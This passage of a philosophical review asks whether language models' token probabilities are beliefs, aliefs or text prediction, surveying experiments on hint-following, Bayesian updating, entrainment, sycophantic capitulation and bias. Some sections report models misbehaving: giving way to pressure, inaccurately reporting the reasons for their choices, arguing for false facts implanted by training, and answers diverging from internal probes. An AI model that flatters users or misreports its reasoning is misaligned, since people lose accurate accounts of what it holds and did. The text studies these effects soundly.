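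Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the full test in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave small reasoning models four-option questions and added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". For each question they collected hundreds of answers, each written after some reasoning, and compared how often a model chose X with and without the hint. They measured the change in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which 50 per cent is 0 and 80 per cent is about 1.4.

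In one version, the prompt stated how often the source was right. Call that share r, and suppose the source's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. It then names X with probability r if X is right and (1 − r)/3 if X is wrong, so the log-odds of X should move by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

The warranted shift is zero when the source is right 25 per cent of the time, because it is then only guessing, and negative below that. But the Qwen and Gemma models moved towards X even when the prompt said that the source was right 25 per cent of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced an average shift of about 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50 to 61 per cent.

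The same models handled plain denial much better. When a professor said that the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma, which would take an answer from 50 per cent to about 4 and 18 per cent respectively. If a source that is never right names X, then X must be wrong, so a model that accepts this description of the source has at least as good a reason to avoid X as when the professor denies it. Yet both models became more likely to answer X. This looks a good deal like hyperopacity, although working out what a source's constant errors imply takes an extra step, and these models have only a few billion parameters.

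The belief view can explain this as gullibility, a common fault in believers. On the text-prediction view, models follow hints because hints in exam-like texts are usually worth following, and sources that are always wrong rarely appear. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation closer to habit. They trained a tiny network on an artificial task and then rewarded it for choosing whatever answer a hint named. It came to follow hints even from a source that carried no information, though it followed an informative source more. They had no access to the training of the full-sized models, so they couldn't check whether the same thing had happened there.

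Other training can bring models closer to Bayes' theorem. In *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a model gives one of two answers, and a source then asserts the other and states its own reliability, r. If the model's confidence in its first answer was p, the odds in favour of that answer are now p(1 − r) to (1 − p)r, so the model should switch exactly when r is greater than p. After training on preferences between answers, the more confident the model was at first, the more reliable the source had to be to make it switch. It kept its answer when the source was no better than chance, and the pattern held at levels of reliability that weren't in its training. Simple association can't produce this pattern, since every source mentions the rival answer, whatever its reliability. It is less clear what the result shows about the model before that training, because on Helton's view a skill that someone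 still has to add doesn't count.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares the updates that models from five families make with the updates Bayes' theorem requires, and finds a higher correlation in larger and more capable models. This somewhat supports reading the probabilities as beliefs, but correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were always a tenth of the correct size would still have a perfect correlation.

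### Evidence that accumulates

If a model updates as Bayes' theorem requires, then merely imagining evidence shouldn't change its prediction on average. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss of a coin. It generates an imaginary toss and predicts again. If its new figure would be 0.7 after an imagined head and 0.45 after an imagined tail, the average is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6

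as it should be. If the figures were 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be 0.68, and the model would have talked itself into expecting heads without learning anything. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this requirement, known as the *martingale property*, on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their three artificial tasks, it held over short imagined sequences in some settings, but predictions drifted over longer ones. They concluded that models don't learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way.

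Drift like this is easy to understand in a text predictor, because an imagined head, once written, is as much a part of the text as a real one. It is harder to tell whether a belief is drifting. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that changes in a model's predictions are hard to distinguish from chance variation when only samples are available, so it applies the same test directly to the probabilities.

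A prediction also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin's bias, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so another head raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 after two tosses, but only to about 0.51 after forty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this firmness the *weight* of a belief and measure it as the number of new tosses equivalent to the old evidence.

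Researchers told nine open models about a coin, either by listing its tosses or by summarising how many were heads, and then added new tosses. A Bayesian would count 64 old tosses as 64 in either form. These models counted them as between 20 and 53 when listed and between 9 and 151 when summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The count also changed with the wording of the question. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B counted the list as 24 tosses and the summary as 128. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it counted the list as 53 and the summary as 42.

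For six of the models, Li and colleagues read the answers from token probabilities, and these results give less support to calling those probabilities credences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of "H" as the next outcome followed the list of tosses quite well, rising about 7 points for every 10-point rise in the share of heads. But it barely changed in response to a source that stated the chance of heads. When the researchers asked for an estimate instead, the model's answer followed the stated chance and barely changed with the list. If the model had a single belief about the coin, both answers should reflect it. The difference is easier to explain as text prediction, because the first task is to continue a list of tosses and the second is to answer a question.

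Where the new tosses appeared on the page also mattered. When they continued the original list on the same line, instead of starting a new one, they didn't change Llama's prediction at all. If the alief view is right, we would expect presentation to matter like this. But presentation affects people too. Psychologists have found that human confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is, so a defender of the belief view can treat uneven weighting as a familiar kind of irrationality.

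Much of the problem disappears when a model reasons in writing. Three of the open models wrote out the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarised. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Li and colleagues suggest that models don't keep a running record of how much evidence they have, but work it out again from the text each time. Among current commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol still gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. The researchers could see only the commercial models' replies, not their token probabilities.

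Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference on a harder task. They invented classes of protein, along with their names and properties, and told each model how likely every experimental result was for each class. The model then chose experiments, saw the results and gave a probability for each of eight classes. Without reasoning, all five models they tested ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning turned on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

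This result is hard to explain on Gottlieb and colleagues' view that models only associate. Training can't have linked these proteins to these results, since neither existed before the experiment. They could call writing out Bayes' theorem a learned habit, but then inference would have as little left to add as in the oven example. The result is much weaker evidence about immediate token probabilities, because it depends on text that the model writes before it answers.

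The answers can also contradict each other from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and checked whether the answers followed rules such as giving one event the same probability under two descriptions. When each question had its own conversation, most combinations of model and rule produced contradictions more than half the time. When all the questions shared a conversation, so that the models had access to their earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30. Potash's newer models did much better across separate conversations, so the problem may be shrinking.

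### Words that carry no evidence

Putting a word in a prompt tends to make that word more likely to come next, even if it was picked at random. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports this effect, called *contextual entrainment*, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. False statements had a stronger effect than random words, so the meaning of the added text influenced the size of the effect but wasn't necessary for it to occur.

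Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models for the same effect with whole sentences. They might put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, then measure the probability of that same sentence as the reply. In the six versions they examined most closely, the average log-probability per token rose by about 2, so a typical token became roughly seven and a half times as likely.

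The answers also got worse. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79 per cent of such questions correctly with nothing added, 45 per cent after a true sentence about something else, and 22 per cent after a false one such as "Tokyo is part of France". The post-trained version's accuracy fell less, from 79 per cent to 73 after the true sentence and 55 after the false one. A credulous believer could take the false sentence about Tokyo as testimony and be swayed by it. But the true sentence about Paris is no evidence about Tokyo, and the fall it caused is among the clearest results in favour of association. Text prediction can also explain that fall, since a statement that appears once in a text is fairly likely to appear again, in the same or a similar form.

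Someone who reads token probabilities as beliefs might answer that the probability of repeating a sentence isn't a credence. Hofweber and colleagues define credence using only replies that agree or disagree with a question, so entrainment alone doesn't count against their definition. But the loss of accuracy does raise a doubt, because the same pull may affect "Yes" and "No" whenever one of them appears earlier in the prompt.

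Liu and Chu then traced much of the effect to a small part of the network. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens, and switching off between 2 and 4 per cent of them cut entrainment by nearly half. Accuracy without any added sentence fell by only 2.3 points on average, and accuracy with a distracting sentence rose in five of the six versions. So there seems to be a partly separate influence that pushes towards whatever the text has just mentioned, and the rest of the network often does better without it. This fits the idea that something like an alief contributes to a token's score better than the idea that the final probability *is* an alief. (Nothing in the experiment suggests that the heads contribute a feeling.)

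Simple association is a harder way to explain the results in *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026). The paper reports how five models judged claims about wind energy after seeing material on other subjects, which neither stated the false claims nor gave any evidence for them. All five models still accepted more of the false claims, with increases of about 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. Acceptance rose 14 points more for false claims than for true ones, though the models already accepted about 89 per cent of the true ones, which left less room for an increase.

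Since the prompts never mentioned the claims, repetition can't explain the change. The prompt may have altered the supposed author. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why a text predictor would keep track of the kind of author. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1 per cent of the event mentions that annotators were certain about were false. Given one false mention, another from the same article was also false about 4.3 per cent of the time. This is only indirect evidence about unreliable writers, because the labels concern whether events in the text really happened, and an accurate article can report that something didn't. But if falsehoods do cluster, a model can predict text better by working out what sort of document it is in, and how likely it is to agree with a claim about wind turbines could then change with no new evidence about them.

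### Facts added by training

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the false facts they were trained on, and also tried to argue the models out of those facts. A second model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. The trained models mostly kept to the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade the second model of it. The researchers also tried adding facts by directly editing particular parts of the network, but this tended to produce one consequence of a fact without the others.

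Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of deep belief, whereas Helton requires a believer to be *able* to give up the belief. The two ideas are compatible if the model resists weak objections and would yield to strong evidence. But nobody has shown that anything short of more training would dislodge the facts that survived every challenge, and a fixed association would survive those challenges too.

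Models held on to plausible false facts, such as invented recent events and subtle technical errors, much more firmly than to ones that contradicted basic science. A believer should behave like this, since a claim that conflicts with more of what she knows needs more evidence. But association could also explain the difference, since claims that contradict basic science have more old associations to overcome. The result therefore doesn't favour either account much.

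The researchers also tested the models' internal activations with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. This is good evidence that training changed more than the models' outputs, but it is not decisive, because facts supplied in a prompt often passed the same test even though the models stopped asserting them when challenged.

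Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after training it on 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained new probes to find any consistent difference between the two sets. The probes distinguished most of the falsehoods from the truths, but not the most plausible ones, which were invented recent events. Even the falsehoods a probe could distinguish weren't necessarily ones the model disbelieved, because the probe could be detecting some other difference. One probe seemed to respond partly to how ordinary a statement was, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. Probes measure the network's internal activity, so this evidence supports the view that a belief lies behind the token probabilities more directly than it supports treating the probabilities as beliefs.

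In one test, Sutradhar and Roger gave models the text "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", with various names in place of Hogwarts, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next token. The model they had trained on thousands of tagged facts still separated real things from invented ones well, but models trained on documents about one false fact had become worse at it. This would be odd if the training had only given them one new belief, since someone who reads that cakes bake at 450°F has no reason to become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. It makes more sense if the documents also strengthened a general tendency to treat whatever appears in a text as real, which could be a habit or a changed expectation about what kind of text comes next.

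### Pressure without evidence

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes earlier work in which models gave fairly consistent answers when someone reworded or translated a simple factual question. In their own experiment, the researchers tried to talk 16 models out of five statements that hardly anyone doubts: the Earth is round, people have landed on the Moon, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors from February 2026.

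The researchers repeated each 20-turn conversation five times for each model and statement. The user never offered evidence against the statement itself, but sometimes appealed to friendship and trust, and sometimes argued that a model has only its training data to go on, can't check any of it, and so can't really know anything. Every model in the first group eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The newer ones held out longer and often saw through the appeals to friendship, but the researchers still found arguments that worked.

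The scoring made it fairly easy for a model to count as giving way. One run out of five was enough, and suspending judgement counted the same as saying that the Earth was flat. Nobody tested human volunteers with the same 20 turns. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these statements didn't work as *core beliefs* for the models, meaning commitments that a thinker protects even when she can't answer an argument against them. The models may still have had beliefs about the Earth.

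The result doesn't fit the alief view very well. People who tremble on the Skywalk are supposed to keep trembling whatever arguments they hear, but the newer models gave way mainly to philosophical arguments. An appeal to friendship could trigger a trained habit of pleasing the user by agreeing, but that habit isn't an alief about the shape of the Earth. Text prediction explains why both kinds of pressure work. After the assistant has made several concessions, another becomes a likely continuation of the conversation, even though the evidence about the Earth hasn't changed.

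The belief view could still be right if the models were only going along with the user, without believing the claim. The prompts discouraged the models from accepting a claim merely for the sake of discussion, and the researchers excluded replies that openly did so, but they acknowledge that other replies may have done so without saying it. They recorded only what the models wrote, not the probabilities of the answer tokens or the models' internal activity. They suggest next checking whether a model's internal representation of the disputed claim also changes when it gives in.

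## Whether they guide action and can conflict with a separate belief

We notice the alief in people on the Skywalk because they pull back from the edge while everything else they say and do shows that they trust the glass. Without that trust, pulling back would only be a sign of doubt. So anyone who calls a model's token probabilities discordant aliefs has to find something else in the model that functions as the belief and show that the two conflict at the same time.

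### How to tell what someone believes

Gendler does not define belief in *Alief and Belief*, but she relies on four signs of what the people in her examples believe. When asked directly, the visitor says without hesitation that the walkway is safe. If she had to bet, she would bet that it is. When she thinks about what her other beliefs imply, she reaches the same conclusion. Her behaviour as a whole also fits this belief, since she did walk out onto the glass. Researchers can look for a rough equivalent of each sign in a model.

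| What Gendler looks for in a person | What researchers can look for in a model |
|---|---|
| What she says when asked | The full answer it writes |
| How she bets | Whether it answers or abstains when mistakes are costly |
| What she concludes from her other beliefs | Answers to questions that depend on the claim |
| What her overall behaviour points to | A pattern across many choices |

The philosopher H. H. Price described *half-belief*, a state that is easy to confuse with alief. A person acts on a half-belief in some situations and drops it in others, even though the evidence is the same in both. For example, a man steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, although he would deny that ladders bring bad luck. When he is about to miss a train, he walks under the ladder without qualms.

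Gendler agrees that the ladder case might go like this, but not that her own cases do. If she had to cross a glass bridge over a 1,000-foot chasm to catch her train, she would have plenty of qualms, and she isn't sure she could do it without closing her eyes. Closing them would help because it removes the sight that activates the alief, which needing to catch the train would not do.

Raising the stakes should therefore help to tell these states apart. Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. With a credence of p in its answer, it gains on average

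p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). A model with a credence of 0.75 should answer when L is 1, because it needs only 50 per cent, and abstain when L is 9, because it then needs 90. Its choice changes but its credence doesn't.

To separate half-belief from alief, we can add an emergency to the example of the invented model that was less inclined to call the drink safe when the label read "not sodium cyanide". Somebody urgently needs sugar, and only the bottle with that label is within reach. If the model's extra reluctance disappears, it was like a half-belief. If the reluctance remains while the model recommends the drink anyway, it is more like an alief. But the emergency is only more text to the model, and it could change which words are likely to come next even though nothing is at stake.

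### The first token and the written answer

Researchers who test models with multiple-choice questions often treat the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's choice, without reading the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method with the written answers of six assistants. On questions from opinion surveys, the two disagreed 66 per cent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13 per cent for the largest. On a general knowledge exam, they disagreed 51 and 13 per cent of the time for the same two models, and between 9 and 15 per cent for three models from Mistral.

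This mismatch may come from the scoring method rather than from a model leaning towards one answer and giving another. If an assistant is likely to start its reply with "Sure", every answer letter has a low probability of coming first, but the method still picks the highest-ranked one. Refusals cause the same problem. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every exam question about moral scenarios, but researchers could still score its letter probabilities. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where a high probability for "A" has nothing to do with option A.

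Random sampling can produce disagreement too. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a paper on tests for misgendering, finds that how often generated text must, at a minimum, differ from an answer based on probabilities depends on how dominant the most likely token is. A model that gives "True" a probability of 75 per cent will sometimes answer "False" when sampled, even though both the probability and the answer come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main results by always taking the most probable token.

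One of their results does look a little like alief. They put a dummy question in the instructions to show the format, with "Answer: C" underneath. For the largest Llama 2, C was then the most probable letter about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under a different instruction. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly. The example letter was irrelevant to the survey questions, yet it strongly influenced the first token. It influenced the full answers less, though replacing "C" with "A/B/C" shifted those as well.

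*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first tokens when researchers altered the prompts. However, the two were about equally robust in the one model whose first tokens matched its written answers. First-token probabilities may therefore be unstable mainly when they concern words the model wasn't going to write. This suggests that the gap in robustness doesn't come from the model having one unstable state and one stable one.

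### Before and after written reasoning

If token probabilities are like aliefs, we might expect a model's immediate answer to differ from the one it gives after reasoning. The experiments with coins and invented proteins fit this, since models handled the evidence much better when they reasoned in writing. But the two answers don't conflict the way fear and trust do on the Skywalk, where a person has both at once. When a model reasons its way to a new answer, the network calculates a new distribution from the whole text, including the reasoning, and the old distribution doesn't persist alongside it. The model is like someone who guesses at a sum, works it out and changes her mind.

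A discordant response would have to persist despite the reasoning, as Gendler's search for her wallet did despite her own explanation that she didn't have it. A model would do something similar if it wrote that both bottles contained only sugar but still showed extra reluctance about the one labeled cyanide. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested came fairly close, since they reasoned first and still followed hints from a source that was never right. But if they hadn't worked out that they should avoid such hints, they had no belief that conflicted with their tendency to follow them.

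A high probability on one first token may also have little to do with the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 4 31B had to begin its answers to school maths problems with tokens ranked from the most likely to the twentieth most likely, and then finished them itself. The base version got 70 per cent right when it began with the most likely token and 55 per cent when it began with the twentieth. The post-trained version gave its most likely token a probability of 99.5 per cent, about three million times that of the twentieth, but its accuracy was nearly the same with either.

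These tokens only begin a solution, so the result doesn't count against Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence. But it shows that post-training can produce an extremely strong preference for one word without a matching difference in outcomes. That is much more like a habit of speech than like discord, because nothing in the model seems to oppose it.

### Outputs and probes

If a model has beliefs that its outputs don't express, a probe might find them. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two small, old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They recorded which answer each model assigned a higher probability, and trained a simple probe to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They also tried a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the probe's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J.

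| Questions | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false statements written by volunteers and paid workers | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe did better on all three sets. Earlier researchers had taken gaps like this to mean that models know the truth and say something else. Liu and colleagues checked how confident the probe and the output were when they disagreed. Often the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, which they call confabulation. In other cases, each was better on different questions, which is why averaging them helped. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and add that even this wouldn't be enough to show that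 a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. Such cases were rare except on the true and false statements, where the probe also made many errors. They worded their questions in only one way, and suspect that better wording would have changed the results, especially on the true and false statements, where GPT-J's outputs were no better than guesses.

The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the statements, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the web questions. So a probe can outperform a model's answers without revealing a hidden belief.

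To count as evidence of belief, a probe has to respond to truth rather than to something that usually accompanies it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this by negating statements. They trained probes on the internal activity of LLaMA 30B, a Meta model, as it processed simple statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

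A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes scored between that and chance. They behaved a little like the people who avoided the bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide". But a probe is a separate program from the model, so the mistake may have been in the probe rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose, but only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

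They also tried a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two numbers that add up to about 1, and to avoid giving both 0.5. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the hope is that the probe will learn to tell which. In two of the three layers tested, it learned to detect the word "not" instead. Its average output in those layers was 0.97 and 0.99 for statements without a negation, and 0.04 and 0.01 for those with one. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

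These results come from one model from 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more varied examples would produce better probes. Slocum and colleagues later trained probes that classified implanted falsehoods in line with how the model behaved, but that result doesn't show how well the probes would classify negated statements.

Even a very accurate probe might pick up information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he still buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a disagreement between a probe and an output is a conflict within the model only if the model uses what the probe has found. Otherwise, the probe hasn't located the belief that token probabilities are supposed to conflict with.

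### Confidence and the decision to answer

Abstaining is the closest thing to Gendler's bet that researchers have studied in detail here, because a model that abstains gives up the chance of being right to avoid being wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave the option it chose. They then asked the same questions in new prompts with a fifth option, abstaining, and advised the model to use it if no answer was clearly correct.

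OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in the probability it had given its answer the first time made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 0.77. The probability's effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant facts could be looked up. A probability from one prompt therefore helped to predict a different kind of choice in another, as we would expect if it reflected a degree of belief.

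Kumaran and colleagues had first rescaled these probabilities with a temperature of 4.1, chosen to make GPT-4o well calibrated on a separate set of questions. With two options, this turns 99 per cent into about 75. The rescaled probabilities explained more than twice as much of the variation in abstention as the raw ones. This partly answers the worry that choosing a temperature to improve calibration is circular, because the researchers chose theirs without looking at abstention and it still helped to predict abstention.

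Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, and agreed with them only loosely. But each measure improved predictions of when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. In Gemma 3 27B, probes could partly recover both measures from the network's activity just before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each is an incomplete reading of a richer internal state. If so, the token probability captures only part of the confidence that the model acts on.

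They then altered that activity directly, by adding or subtracting the average difference between 25 confident cases and 25 less confident ones. Gemma abstained 66.5 per cent of the time at one extreme and 7 per cent at the other. This is a large effect, but it is less clear that confidence caused it. The researchers had picked the cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, which the model did by producing the token "5". Adding the difference therefore pushed the model away from "5". They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift partly by the fall in the probability of "5". The earlier experiment is better evidence, because abstaining wasn't an option when they measured confidence.

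In a last experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain unless their confidence was above a stated threshold. Raising the threshold is a bit like raising the stakes. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the probabilities from the first prompts still helped to predict which questions it would answer. It was very cautious, abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent even when its confidence was 80 per cent. The results also depended on wording. Gemma hardly ever abstained with the prompt used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

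A half-belief should have disappeared as the threshold rose, and this lean didn't. But it doesn't look like an alief either, because it combined with the instruction in a fairly sensible way instead of working against it. Someone who hesitates on a glass bridge isn't using her fear to decide whether the bridge is safe. The result also makes it risky to read credences from token probabilities. When GPT-4o had a threshold to follow, the probabilities of its answers already reflected that threshold, so they showed its decision as well as its confidence.

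### Stated reasons and actual choices

Gendler's last sign is what a person's behaviour as a whole indicates. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' behaviour with what they say about themselves. In each problem, a model chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems.

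Suppose the estimated weights are 1.5 per level for a drug's efficacy and 1.0 per level for its safety. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and they are equal on everything else. A gains 1.5 for being one level better on efficacy, and B gains 2.0 for being two levels better on safety. B leads by 0.5 in log-odds, so the model should choose it about 62 per cent of the time, with safety as the attribute behind the choice.

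The estimates predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on the new problems, but the attribute a model named was the one with the largest estimated effect only 61.0 per cent of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they almost never chose an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when it was among the four. Many of the mismatches occurred where the top two attributes had similar effects. The rate of disagreement was 42 per cent in those cases and 11 per cent where one attribute was clearly ahead. But in 314 cases of disagreement, removing the attribute with the largest estimated effect changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named.

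GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B all named the estimated attribute more often with reasoning turned on, whatever they were choosing between. The Ministral model named it less often with reasoning on, but Freedman and Toni had to compare two separately trained versions of that model.

So what a model says can differ from what its behaviour suggests, but this differs from the conflict on the Skywalk, where the visitor believes the glass is safe and fears it anyway. A model that chooses a drug for its safety and then gives durability as the reason has described its own choice wrongly, but it needn't have two opposed attitudes to the drug. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most a weak, local form of belief, which consists in the pattern of their choices and which they can only partly report.

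### Stereotypes that a model disavows

A standard case in the debate about alief is a person who sincerely rejects racism but still reacts to people along racial lines. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something that looks similar in models. When a question didn't contain enough information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. But when they asked it to write "white" or "black" after each word in a list, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

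The bias also affected decisions. When GPT-4 was asked to write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one, it tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. Biases in decisions were weaker than those in word association, but they also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

The word task doesn't establish that these models believe in equality but alieve the stereotypes. It is a looser version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words by pressing keys. Speed matters in that test because it leaves people little chance to reflect. A person asked to pair the words with no time limit could deliberately produce the stereotyped list just because she knew the stereotype. Albahari (2013) also connects alief with speed, arguing in *Alief or belief?* that its biological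 function is to ready an animal for action by speeding up its reactions. A language model normally takes no longer to produce an unlikely token than a likely one, so its probabilities don't speed up its responses in this way.

Bai and colleagues say they don't want to use psychology to speculate about the mechanisms behind the models' biases. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, warn that "implicit" and "explicit", which in psychology distinguish automatic from controlled thinking, mostly distinguish indirect from direct questions in research on models. They studied attitudes to Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that grew up in multicultural cities. People associated it with speakers from migrant backgrounds on both kinds of test, and many models did too, so an indirect test doesn't always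 reveal something that a model would deny if asked.

When the two conflict, post-training may be part of the reason. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that training models to match human values increased their bias on word-association tasks, which they attribute to the models becoming less aware of race. This fits poorly with the idea that the bias is a habit left over from pretraining, with a newer belief on top.

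There is also little evidence that language models have a separate belief that can override the alief. Abramski and colleagues found that people's gender bias was lower in word networks built from definitions and categories than in those built from free association, so deliberate knowledge may help people keep bias in check. The two small models they tested showed no consistent pattern. GPT-4's careful answers to direct questions might also be a trained response, in which case the conflict is between two habits rather than between a habit and a belief.

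### One system and many prompts

All of this might have a simpler explanation, which is that a network produces different distributions for different texts. If a model favors one answer when it has to give a letter, another when it can write a paragraph, and a third when it has to rate its own answer, it may just be one system responding to three prompts. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly argue that no prompt, however clever, can reveal what a model really thinks independently of context. They add that the same problem arises with people. Some economists argue that people who answer differently when a question is reworded may be drawing reasonable conclusions from the wording.

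This explanation fits the first-token results well, since researchers were often measuring words the model wouldn't have written. It also fits the stereotype results, since a direct question about race and a word-sorting game are very different texts. Albahari discusses the possibility that people whose words and actions conflict *shift* between believing something and believing its opposite. Disagreement between a model's answers to separate prompts looks more like shifting than like alief.

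Albahari thinks no single description fits every human case. A visitor who hesitates before stepping on to the glass has a belief that it is safe and an alief that conflicts with it. But someone with a phobia may say that the glass is safe, be willing to bet on it, and still refuse to step on to it. Albahari thinks this person has two contradictory beliefs, because the fear determines what the person does. If a model's associations reliably determined its choices while its statements contradicted them, we might call those associations beliefs too, by the same reasoning.

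The one-system explanation is less satisfying when the competing influences occur in a single prompt. When Liu and Chu switched off the attention heads that favour repetition, a distracting sentence affected most models less, so something else in the network must have been favouring the right answer at the same time. This is the closest match to the Skywalk among these experiments, and switching off the heads is a little like closing one's eyes on the bridge. The result doesn't require two systems, since a person on the Skywalk is also one system with competing parts.

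But if the conflict takes place there, the token probability is its outcome, not one side of it. These experiments also don't show that whatever favours the right answer is a belief. To show that, researchers would have to change a single internal state and see the model's written answer, its willingness to bet and its conclusions about related questions all change with it. If the effect of the cyanide label stayed the same throughout, even when the stakes were high, the model would have something much like an alief in conflict with something much like a belief.

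## What each view implies about lying and sincerity

A visitor trembling on the Skywalk tells her friend that the glass is safe. She isn't lying, because she believes it. A ticket seller who knows that a panel has cracked also says that the glass is safe. He is lying, though he stands on it calmly because he has done so every day for years. To judge these two speakers, we need to know what they believe, and their automatic reactions would mislead us about both. To judge a language model in the same way, we would have to know which of its states, if any, is its belief.

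### What makes a statement a lie

Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a person lies if she makes a statement she believes to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it.

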